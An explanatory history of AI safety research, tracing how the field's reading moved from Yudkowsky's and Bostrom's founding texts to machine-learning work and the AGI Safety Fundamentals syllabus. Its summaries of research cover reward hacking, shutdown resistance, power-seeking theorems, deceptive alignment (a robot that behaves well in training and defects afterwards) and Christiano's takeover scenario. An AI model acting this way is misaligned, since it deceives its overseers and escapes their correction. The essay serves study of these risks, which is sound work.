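# How AI safety moved from a few founders' essays to a wide body of reading

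## Which texts founded the field, and what would it mean for them to lose their place?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the field concerns alignment. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls a system aligned if its behaviour fits the values of some specified party, which could be one individual, an organization or all of humanity. The part of the field discussed here deals with harm on the scale of human extinction. That worry predates the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This remained speculation for decades, until a few people began to work on it full time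 around 2000. For roughly fifteen years, anyone who wanted to learn the subject read mostly what they wrote.

### The founders and their institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such a system human values was an unsolved problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem.

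Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI. It held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

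The third institution was a website. In November 2006 FHI started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and used his posts from the old one as its initial content. According to *A brief history of LessWrong*, activity on the forum fell so low in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared it dead, and a new team relaunched it in 2017.

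Very few people did this work. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) places almost all AI safety work in 2014 at two organizations, MIRI and FHI, which together spent $1.75 million. At the end of 2016, MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Head counts for the whole field are less reliable. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated about 50 full-time equivalents for 2015. A reader who had been around at the time objected that the number was at most 30, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high, because the model assumed that every organization had its present staff from the year it was founded. The same analysis estimates about 1,100 for 2025.

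### The founding texts

Yudkowsky's early papers came first. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for AI systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. It presented benevolence as something engineers would have to design. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depended on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought it would fail in the long term. The work is nearly as long as a book and has a glossary and a list of common questions, so a newcomer could use it as a manual.

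Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky asked whose wishes such a machine should serve. He answered that it should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where those wishes converge. Many readers remember an example of failure in which an AI that learns from the task of making humans smile may end up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

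Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) was the most usable of the early papers for academics. It warned that people overestimate how well they understand AI, and it appeared in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* noted in 2013 that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had summarized Yudkowsky's position in the leading AI textbook. The earliest papers aged less well, and Burden reports that even Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

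The Sequences, the blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote almost daily from 2006 to 2009, cover AI among several topics, but they are mainly about how to think: how to weigh evidence, notice one's own biases and drop a belief that has failed. MIRI's history lists them under Yudkowsky's efforts at field-building. The preface to the 2015 collected edition, *Rationality*, fits that description. In it, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant to help people "solve big, difficult, important problems", and that his largest mistake was not seeing that practising this way of thinking was harder than knowing the theory. GreaterWrong's *Rationality* describes the 333 collected essays as a long-form introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI and substantial parts of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A newcomer who read them learned a vocabulary and a style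 of argument, but had to find research problems elsewhere.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the technical agenda MIRI released in December 2014, sets out three main challenges. The first is to design an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, and the second is to specify beneficial goals formally. The third is to make the agent cooperate with programmers who want to correct it, since early designs would certainly contain mistakes.

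Soares and Fallenstein's case for starting with theory rests on an analogy with chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from a position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the outcomes. The full tree is far too large to build, but it is hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program without the idea of the tree. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for intelligence in general. People in the field use the term "agent foundations" for this kind of work, which studies idealized agents mathematically with no particular machine learning method in mind.

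One of the supporting papers gives an example of such a problem. It concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let its overseers correct it, and considers an agent with an off switch. In Burden's retelling, if the agent assigns too low a value to shutdown, it will resist anyone who reaches for the switch. If the value is too high, it has a reason to make its overseers press the switch. Setting the value so that the agent is indifferent also fails, because the agent then has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

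MIRI published the agenda with six such papers and an annotated bibliography, and hoped that the open problems in them would guide researchers "eager to do early work on AI alignment". A newcomer with mathematical training could start on these problems right away. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* notes that the agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that was already transforming the rest of AI.

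Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared earlier in 2014. According to Sandberg, Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and MIRI's agenda uses that definition in its opening lines. The book's best-known example is a machine that has the sole goal of making paperclips and turns the Earth into a factory for them. Limiting the number of paperclips does not obviously help. A machine told to make exactly one million can never be certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep counting and to turn the planet into equipment for counting better.

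The book was a bestseller and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Unlike the earlier texts, it gave newcomers the whole argument in one volume, written by an Oxford philosopher. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator GiveWell called it the most detailed argument for a particular risk from AI. GiveWell did not endorse all of the arguments and advised reading the book with some of the replies.

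### The two ideas that later courses kept

Two claims from these texts spread independently of them. Bostrom gave the claims their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a journal article he wrote while working on the book.

Bostrom argued that almost any degree of intelligence can, in principle, go together with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve almost any goal. A brilliant machine's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

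Bostrom could answer the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and want to do it without denying that moral facts exist, or even that fully grasping them would move anyone to act. He needed only the possibility of a system that plans superbly but lacks whatever faculty such a grasp requires. He borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

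The thesis is weaker than it can sound, because it concerns only what is possible. Bostrom added that it does not mean giving a machine any goal one likes is easy. Some combinations of intelligence and goals may also be unstable, since a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong later defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*.

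The other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The plainest example is staying in existence. An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists, whether or not it values its own survival. Acquiring resources and keeping its present goals from being altered are useful in the same way. Bostrom credited the idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had written in 2008 of "basic drives" in AI systems. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas people file their tax returns because they have reasons to, without feeling any urge. He also thought the pattern had exceptions. An agent might deliberately change its own goals, for instance, if others could read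 them and would only deal with an agent that valued keeping its promises.

Together, the two claims yield the argument for worrying about advanced AI, which Soares and Fallenstein gave in a paragraph. Nearly all goals are easier to meet with more resources, and people are using many of those resources now. So a superintelligent agent would by default have an incentive to take them, and therefore also to deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change it.

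The argument is weakest at the phrase "by default". Orthogonality establishes that dangerous goals are possible, but not how often a given way of building AI would produce them. Burden also questions the period's dominant picture of AI, in which a superintelligent system maximizes expected utility, meaning that it acts to get the highest average score on some fixed measure of what it wants. Humans are the most generally intelligent species around, and they do not obviously behave that way. Burden nevertheless teaches both theses in a 2023 textbook chapter.

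### Three ways to lose a place

A canon here means the set of texts that a field's members are expected to know and that its courses and papers refer to. The founding texts plausibly formed a canon for the small circle of people who worked on the subject before 2015, and who had largely written it themselves. Bostrom's 2012 article quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which appeared in a volume Bostrom had co-edited, and MIRI's agenda draws on Bostrom's book from its first paragraph.

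A field professionalizes when it gains paid posts, training courses, peer-reviewed venues and shared methods. AI safety had begun to do so by 2016, when more than 50 organizations had programmes on it and total spending had reached perhaps $6.6 million. Sandberg writes that FHI's researchers began publishing regularly at AI conferences, partly because AI practitioners doubted that the subject contained any real science.

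People who say that the founding texts have lost their place may mean that courses no longer assign them. Reading lists show fairly directly whether this is true, especially where a course separates required core reading from optional reading. A list records what the organizers chose, though, and students may read more or much less.

They may instead mean that researchers no longer use the ideas. Citations and pingbacks, which are links to a LessWrong post from elsewhere on the site, are imperfect measures of this. A researcher can cite *Superintelligence* out of courtesy without using its ideas, or build an experiment on instrumental convergence and cite only a recent paper or nothing at all.

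Or they may mean that people in the field no longer treat the opinion of an author such as Yudkowsky or Bostrom as a reason to believe something. The evidence on this is mostly testimony from people recalling whom they used to trust, and they often have a stake in the answer.

A text can suffer one of these losses without the others. A student can learn both theses from Burden's chapter without reading anything by Bostrom, so the ideas can survive after people stop reading his text. Yudkowsky dismissed most of his own earliest work while his standing was still rising. Even if every AI safety course dropped the Sequences, they could keep their readers on LessWrong, since most of them are not about AI.

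The field's growth makes all of these measures harder to interpret. Suppose the 30 or so people who worked on AI safety in 2015 all kept using the founding texts every day, and nobody who joined later ever did. By 2025 those early researchers would make up less than 3 percent of the field, though none of them had changed their mind. A falling share of citations or readings is therefore weak evidence that anyone turned against these works.

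The claim to be tested is that the founding texts stopped being the field's main reference points after about 2017. The starting point is reasonably clear, at least for technical research. In February 2017, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* still described MIRI's agenda as the largest coherent research project in the field, and urged more people to take up rivals such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by machine learning researchers. If the claim is right, courses designed after that date should take most of their core reading from other writers, and new papers should build mainly on other work. If only the courses or only the citations changed, the claim should be narrowed to teaching or to research.

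## What did researchers begin to write and cite between 2016 and 2020?

Six people at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote the rival agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), for machine learning researchers. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a machine learning system. They complained that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal, and cited Bostrom's book on this point. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which invited imprecise speculation. Their survey of related work lists MIRI and FHI under "Futurist Community" and calls MIRI's approach more philosophical than their own.

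They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward without doing the job, for instance by covering a mess so that it no longer sees it.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check every item the robot throws out, so it has to learn from occasional checks that a stray phone is not a sweet wrapper.
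- Safe exploration: while it experiments with ways of mopping, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its trade on factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer specifies the wrong objective. Oversight becomes difficult when the right objective is impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, a system can do harm while exploring or after a distributional shift, because it has too little experience or the wrong kind.

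Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Writers, including some at MIRI, had long worried about "wireheading", in which a machine seizes control of the reward signal and ignores the task. If a person hands out the reward, the machine has an incentive to coerce that person. Amodei and colleagues treated wireheading as the extreme case of a much more ordinary problem, reward hacking, in which a machine exploits the difference between what the reward measures and what the designer wanted. A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If a designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain.

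Amodei and colleagues also proposed an experiment that a student could start without having any opinion about superintelligence. It built on the "delusion box", an environment other researchers had described in which an agent can distort its own perceptions. Standard reinforcement learning agents use the box to make their reward look high and neglect the world outside. The proposal was to build richer versions, such as a physics simulation in which an agent could alter the light that reaches its sensors, and then search for learning methods that still pursue the outside goal.

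The paper reported no experiments, but others soon built environments for them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small worlds made of squares. Two standard learning algorithms learned to collect the reward they could see well, but failed wherever it differed from what the designers wanted. This was expected, because neither algorithm had a way to detect the difference. The environments were useful as tests that anyone could run on a new method.

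MIRI also responded to machine learning. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for the institute, many of which already interested machine learning researchers. The agenda kept Yudkowsky's 2001 rule against safeguards that depend on a machine's ignorance.

The five problems remained in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still sorted accidents by the 2016 list and used the cleaning robot, although it also cited a later survey with a wider idea of safety. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the case for AI catastrophe, but his *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses an example from the gridworld tests. In that example, an agent that has to keep tomatoes watered puts a bucket over its head so that it sees no dry ones.

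### Training machines on human judgment

Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, later co-wrote three papers about how people can supervise a machine when they cannot write down what they want. In the first and most influential, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train agents on tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but cannot define it in code or demonstrate it.

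Their method runs three processes side by side. An agent acts in a simulated environment. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent then trains on the reward that this network predicts. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model puts the chance that the person prefers the first clip at

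e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Equal totals give even odds, and a one-point lead gives the first clip about a 73 percent chance. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

People judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, the researchers collected 5,500 comparisons. The agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert an agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the American minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

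Researchers also used comparisons to teach behaviour that nobody knew how to reward directly. A simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to do backflips and land upright each time.

One failure was a case of reward hacking, in which an agent exploited a reward model that had captured only part of the goal. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training reduced the problem. The researchers cited Bostrom on misalignment between human values and machine objectives as a reason for the work, but a reader could use the method without accepting anything else in *Superintelligence*.

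Developers later adapted the technique to language models by having people compare written answers instead of clips, and it became a standard step in making chatbots. Researchers also continue to work on the original problem. *PAWS* (2026) still learns from pairs of short clips, because people cannot reliably compare long stretches of behaviour, and *SP3O* (2026) uses no separate reward model.

The method fails when people cannot tell good behaviour from bad. For this case, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most useful true information. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali,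 and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when neither system predicts that another statement would change the judge's mind, so the judge follows a single line of argument without having to see every consideration.

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only run quick checks can normally settle only questions whose answers come with a short proof. If two perfect players debate in front of the same judge, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. People are not quick, reliable algorithms, and Irving and colleagues wrote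 that whether debate works with them is an empirical question.

The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" involved no people. Two competing agents each chose pixels to reveal from an image of a handwritten digit, and a program had to classify the digit from those few pixels. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. These are large gains, but the agents could reveal only real pixels from the image, whereas agents debating in sentences could make false statements.

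By the end of 2020, researchers were treating debate as one part of larger designs. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combined it with tools that let each debater inspect the other's internal workings and show the judge any sign of bad intent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) later tested debate with people. The debaters quoted evidence from a text that the judge could not read in full, and the study found that judges could use the debates to work out the truth.

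Iterated amplification, the other proposal of 2018, builds supervision for hard questions from answers to easier ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) start with a person and an untrained AI system. The person answers the easiest questions alone, and the system learns to copy those answers. The person then splits a slightly harder question into parts, gives the parts to several copies of the system and combines their answers. The system learns to produce the combined answer in one step, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. If this works, the system ends up approximating a huge team of people who have divided the work among themselves, without anyone having to judge a task beyond their ability.

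The researchers tested the scheme on five toy problems, including finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions, but it used about twice as much computation per question. However, the researchers used a hand-written program in place of the person, and they conceded that their results do not "shed any light" on whether people can break up interesting real tasks.

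Later researchers took a different approach to the same difficulty, called weak-to-strong generalization. They ask how much a capable model can learn from a less capable supervisor. *EnsemW2S* (2024), for instance, combines several weak models into a better supervisor for a strong one.

### The bet on ordinary machine learning

All of this work assumed that the AI worth worrying about would resemble the AI that already existed. Christiano defended this assumption in November 2016. He used the term "prosaic" AI for a system that can match human abilities even though its makers discovered nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of building such a system at more than 10 percent and thought that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

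Christiano argued that waiting would gain little, because researchers lacked workable ideas for alignment, and learning the details of future systems would not provide them. He also expected any other kind of advanced AI to reuse many current techniques, so the work would carry over. He thought prosaic AI was the most likely kind to arrive soon, when help would be most valuable. He guessed that an hour of alignment research might matter ten times as much if advanced AI came within fifteen years as if it came later.

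Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could align such systems, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because one has to rule out every possible approach. If the problem was hopeless, people needed to know early, because they would then have to rely on agreements not to build the systems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, they also disagree about what would count as success. According to Christiano, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, while he hoped to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as their makers had been.

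The bet on existing methods has held up. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large trained neural networks, and most technical safety research studies them. This does not settle the dispute with MIRI about whether anyone can align such networks.

Christiano also changed how people imagined an AI catastrophe. In the scenario most people remember from *Superintelligence*, Burden notes, a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over. Christiano doubted that progress would jump this way, because inventors usually build slightly worse versions of a technology first. Christiano's March 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two disasters that could happen even if AI improves gradually and spreads through the whole economy.

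In one of them, which Christiano called going out with a whimper, society gets what it can measure. Trial and error works well for goals with a quick numerical test, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, and badly for goals without one, such as preventing crime. Machine learning widens this gap. A police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors might own companies that are ever more profitable on paper while having less and less say over what those companies do. People notice problems and fix the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

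The other disaster, which Christiano called "going out with a bang", starts inside the training process. Training tries out vast numbers of policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own ends will also score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies. Many different goals would lead a policy to seek influence, so training is more likely to find one. But training improves a system in small steps, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the system is sophisticated enough to scheme. If influence-seeking systems do spread, they behave well for as long as people could still shut them down. Then a war or a natural disaster sets off failures in many systems at once, and people cannot recover control.

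The essay contains no experiments or mathematics, and Christiano remarked that none of its concerns was new. It differed from earlier writing by placing them in a world full of useful commercial systems rather than one with a lone genius machine. Forum writers were still linking to the essay for its slow scenario in 2025, in arguments about "gradual disempowerment", a later name for people losing control of society bit by bit.

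### Old arguments, new machines

Bostrom's theses concern agents that already have goals. The makers of a neural network choose a score and adjust the network until the score is good, without typing in a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what such a network might end up pursuing.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that do well by some objective it represents. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good settings of the network. Sometimes the network it finds might also be an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, and its objective could differ from the score used in training. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes and produced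 humans, who have their own goals and sometimes decide not to have children. It warns that this analogy is only meant to explain the idea and would not survive close scrutiny.

This gives two alignment problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training score that matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means getting the network to adopt that score as its own objective. Suppose an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. It may have learned to go to doors or to red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a new maze with a blue door and red furniture, it might head skilfully for the furniture.

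In the worst case, the network knows that its own objective differs from the one it is being trained for, and hides this. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment. For example, a robot might be trained to go to corner A, while its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible in five rounds, of which only the first two are training. If it goes to B in the first round, training corrects it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds and then to B, it reaches B three times. Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive alignment: the network must have an objective that extends past its next update, know that training is selecting it for some objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. They did not claim to know how likely this was.

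Hubinger and colleagues connected the idea with the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. The research was also tied to the founders through MIRI, which funded it and employed one of the five authors, Scott Garrabrant. But Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace an older term, "optimization daemons", which they thought made the systems sound too much like people.

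Experimenters later produced cases like the red door. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. By 2026 nobody disputed that learned goals can go wrong in this way. Thorstad objects that the examples involve very simple systems, with goals far from any that would lead a machine to disempower humanity. To show that language models have better judgment, Thorstad asked one whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This is weak evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive system would give the same answer.

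Richard Ngo, who later wrote the curriculum for the field's main introductory course, rebuilt the whole argument in 2020. Ngo thought the early work fitted modern machine learning poorly and the recent work was too short and scattered. One reader asked why the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the treacherous turn should be any less relevant to machine learning. Ngo kept much of this material but argued for it from scratch.

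Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* has four premises. The first is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. The second is that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour and the resulting goals sometimes grow in scope. The third is that these goals will by default conflict with human wishes, because those wishes are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are poor. The fourth is that such AIs would then gain control of humanity's future. Ngo was most confident in the first premise and least confident in the second, which the older arguments had mostly assumed. He also conceded that his reasoning about goals might rely too much on comparisons with humans.

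Ngo called this the "second species" argument, and later writers adopted the name. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2024 called the argument the most succinct case for worry but "very far from airtight logic".

### From a philosopher's thesis to a theorem

One founding idea that researchers tried to prove was Bostrom's claim about convergent instrumental goals, which held that agents with very different aims would all tend to gather resources and avoid destruction. In 2012 the claim rested on examples and plausibility. Sceptics replied that it merely projected human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, quoted Bostrom's definition and set out to prove a version of the claim.

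Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states, its actions affect where it goes next, and a reward function assigns each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, so it has more power.

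The proof relies on symmetry, which a small case illustrates. An agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or keep running and later settle in any of three others. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. If a reward function makes the off state the best of the four, swapping the off state's reward with that of any other state makes staying on the better choice. There are three such swaps, so for every reward function that favours shutdown, three favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for environments in which one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus additional options. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed have that structure.

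The sceptics were wrong on one point, because the tendency follows from the structure of the environment and does not depend on human psychology.

But the theorem applies only to most reward functions, and developers do not pick one at random. Burden reports a similar objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Only one arrangement of an aeroplane's windows has all of them shut, so most possible designs have at least one open. Aeroplanes still fly with their windows shut because engineers choose that arrangement. Burden replies that developers may not get the chance to correct their choices if AI systems suddenly become good at deception.

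The theorem also describes perfect play, but real systems only learn to approximate it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extended the theory to learned policies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The paper also notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not aim at reward, and it adds that nobody knows whether the most advanced ones represent shutdown as something to avoid. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) criticizes the theorems for their specific assumptions about what agents value and which choices they face, but accepts that power is useful for many goals. It expects this idea to predict behaviour best when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute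 power.

Thorstad finds a gap in Bostrom's sentence, which moves from the claim that power would help many agents to the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but Thorstad does not rob banks, because other things matter too. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish this. The objection is sound as far as the mathematics goes, since "power" in the theorem can mean simply having two states to choose from instead of one. In 2026 the thesis therefore has a rigorous core, but its application to real systems is disputed. Thorstad, like Turner and colleagues before, starts from Bostrom's 2012 definition.

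## How did the main introductory course change its readings from 2021 to 2026?

Before 2017, a newcomer could read *Superintelligence* for the general argument about advanced AI, or MIRI's 2014 agenda for research problems. By 2020 there was far more to read, and Ngo wrote "AGI safety from first principles" partly because he found the recent work so scattered. The next year he turned that work into a syllabus.

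The course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system whose abilities cover roughly the range of human ones. Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, ran the course online. Dewi Erwan was in charge of the programme and Ngo was in charge of the curriculum. By late 2021 a single round had 25 facilitators and about 150 participants, five times the 30 or so people who had worked on AI safety in 2015. For the round that began in January 2022, the organizers offered each facilitator $1,000 for eight weeks at two to three hours a week.

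BlueDot Impact, a new non-profit, had taken over the course by the time it recruited for the February 2023 round, according to its *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*. BlueDot Impact at one point counted more than 5,000 people trained since 2022, and its *Technical AI Safety* now gives a total of more than 10,000. Both totals include people who took courses on other subjects, such as governance and biosecurity, so fewer people have read the alignment syllabus. The larger total is about nine times the estimated size of the whole field in 2025, so most of these people must have gone on to do something else. Among those who stayed, the course became close to a shared prerequisite. MATS, a programme that trains junior researchers under mentors, wrote its own strategy reading list for an average scholar who "should have completed" the alignment course.

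The format changed little in the early years. Participants read for about two hours a week, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator. After seven weeks, they had several weeks for a project. Each of the seven weeks had a few core readings and a longer list of optional ones. The core readings took up most of the two hours, so they are the better guide to what people read.

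### The November 2021 list

The version that Ngo published in November 2021 has seven weeks of required material, after an optional week on the basics of machine learning:

- Week 1, on AGI: Soares's "Four background claims", the opening of Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles", Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and Holden Karnofsky's summary of a forecast of when AGI might arrive.
- Week 2, on goals: Victoria Krakovna and colleagues on systems that exploit badly specified tasks, the introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization", chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* and two sections of Joe Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?".
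- Week 3, on how catastrophe might happen: Christiano's "What failure looks like" and his overview of alignment research, six pages by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the intelligence explosion, and the part of "Risks from Learned Optimization" about deceptive alignment.
- Week 4, on learning from humans: a lecture by Sergey Levine on imitation, and blog posts on the human preferences experiments and on training a model to summarize text.
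- Week 5, on splitting up hard tasks: readings on summarizing whole books, on "factored cognition" (the research group Ought's name for dividing a problem among many people or systems), on debate and on iterated amplification.
- Week 6, on other paradigms: two readings about Chris Olah's attempts to work out what happens inside neural networks, and two about MIRI's mathematical research.
- Week 7, on governance: Allan Dafoe, Jesse Clifton, Muehlhauser again, and Bostrom's "The vulnerable world hypothesis".

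Each assigned reading counts once, under its first author or under the organization if no person is named. Two extracts from one work count as two readings. The count leaves out the optional introductory week, units devoted only to careers or projects, and any item where participants choose among alternatives. In November 2021, that item was a choice between readings on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what someone wants from what they do.

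That leaves 27 readings. Christiano has four and Hubinger has three. Soares, Bostrom and Muehlhauser have two each, 14 other authors have one each, and Yudkowsky has none.

The effective number of authors is a way to express how widely a list spreads its readings. If ten authors have one reading each, the number is ten. If one of them wrote nearly everything, it falls towards one, however many names appear. To calculate it, square each author's share of the readings, add up the squares and divide one by the total. This is the same as squaring the number of readings and dividing by the sum of the squared counts:

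27² / (4² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 14 × 1²) = 729 / 51 ≈ 14.3.

So the November list was about as diverse as one with a single reading from each of 14 authors.

This result depends heavily on crediting only first authors. Christiano also co-wrote the papers behind the readings on debate, summarizing text and summarizing books, so he contributed to seven of the 27. If those three count as his, the sum of squares rises to 81 and the effective number falls to nine. That is still a fairly wide spread for a seven-week course, but it better reflects how much of the syllabus came from Christiano and his collaborators.

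Despite Yudkowsky's absence, the founders and their institute accounted for six of the readings, or 22 percent of the list. Bostrom wrote two, and people then on MIRI's staff wrote the other four: Soares's two essays, the extract from Muehlhauser and Salamon, and "Embedded agents" by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. The share rises to a third if Hubinger's three readings are counted as MIRI's, which is debatable. MIRI funded his 2019 paper, and he later joined the institute.

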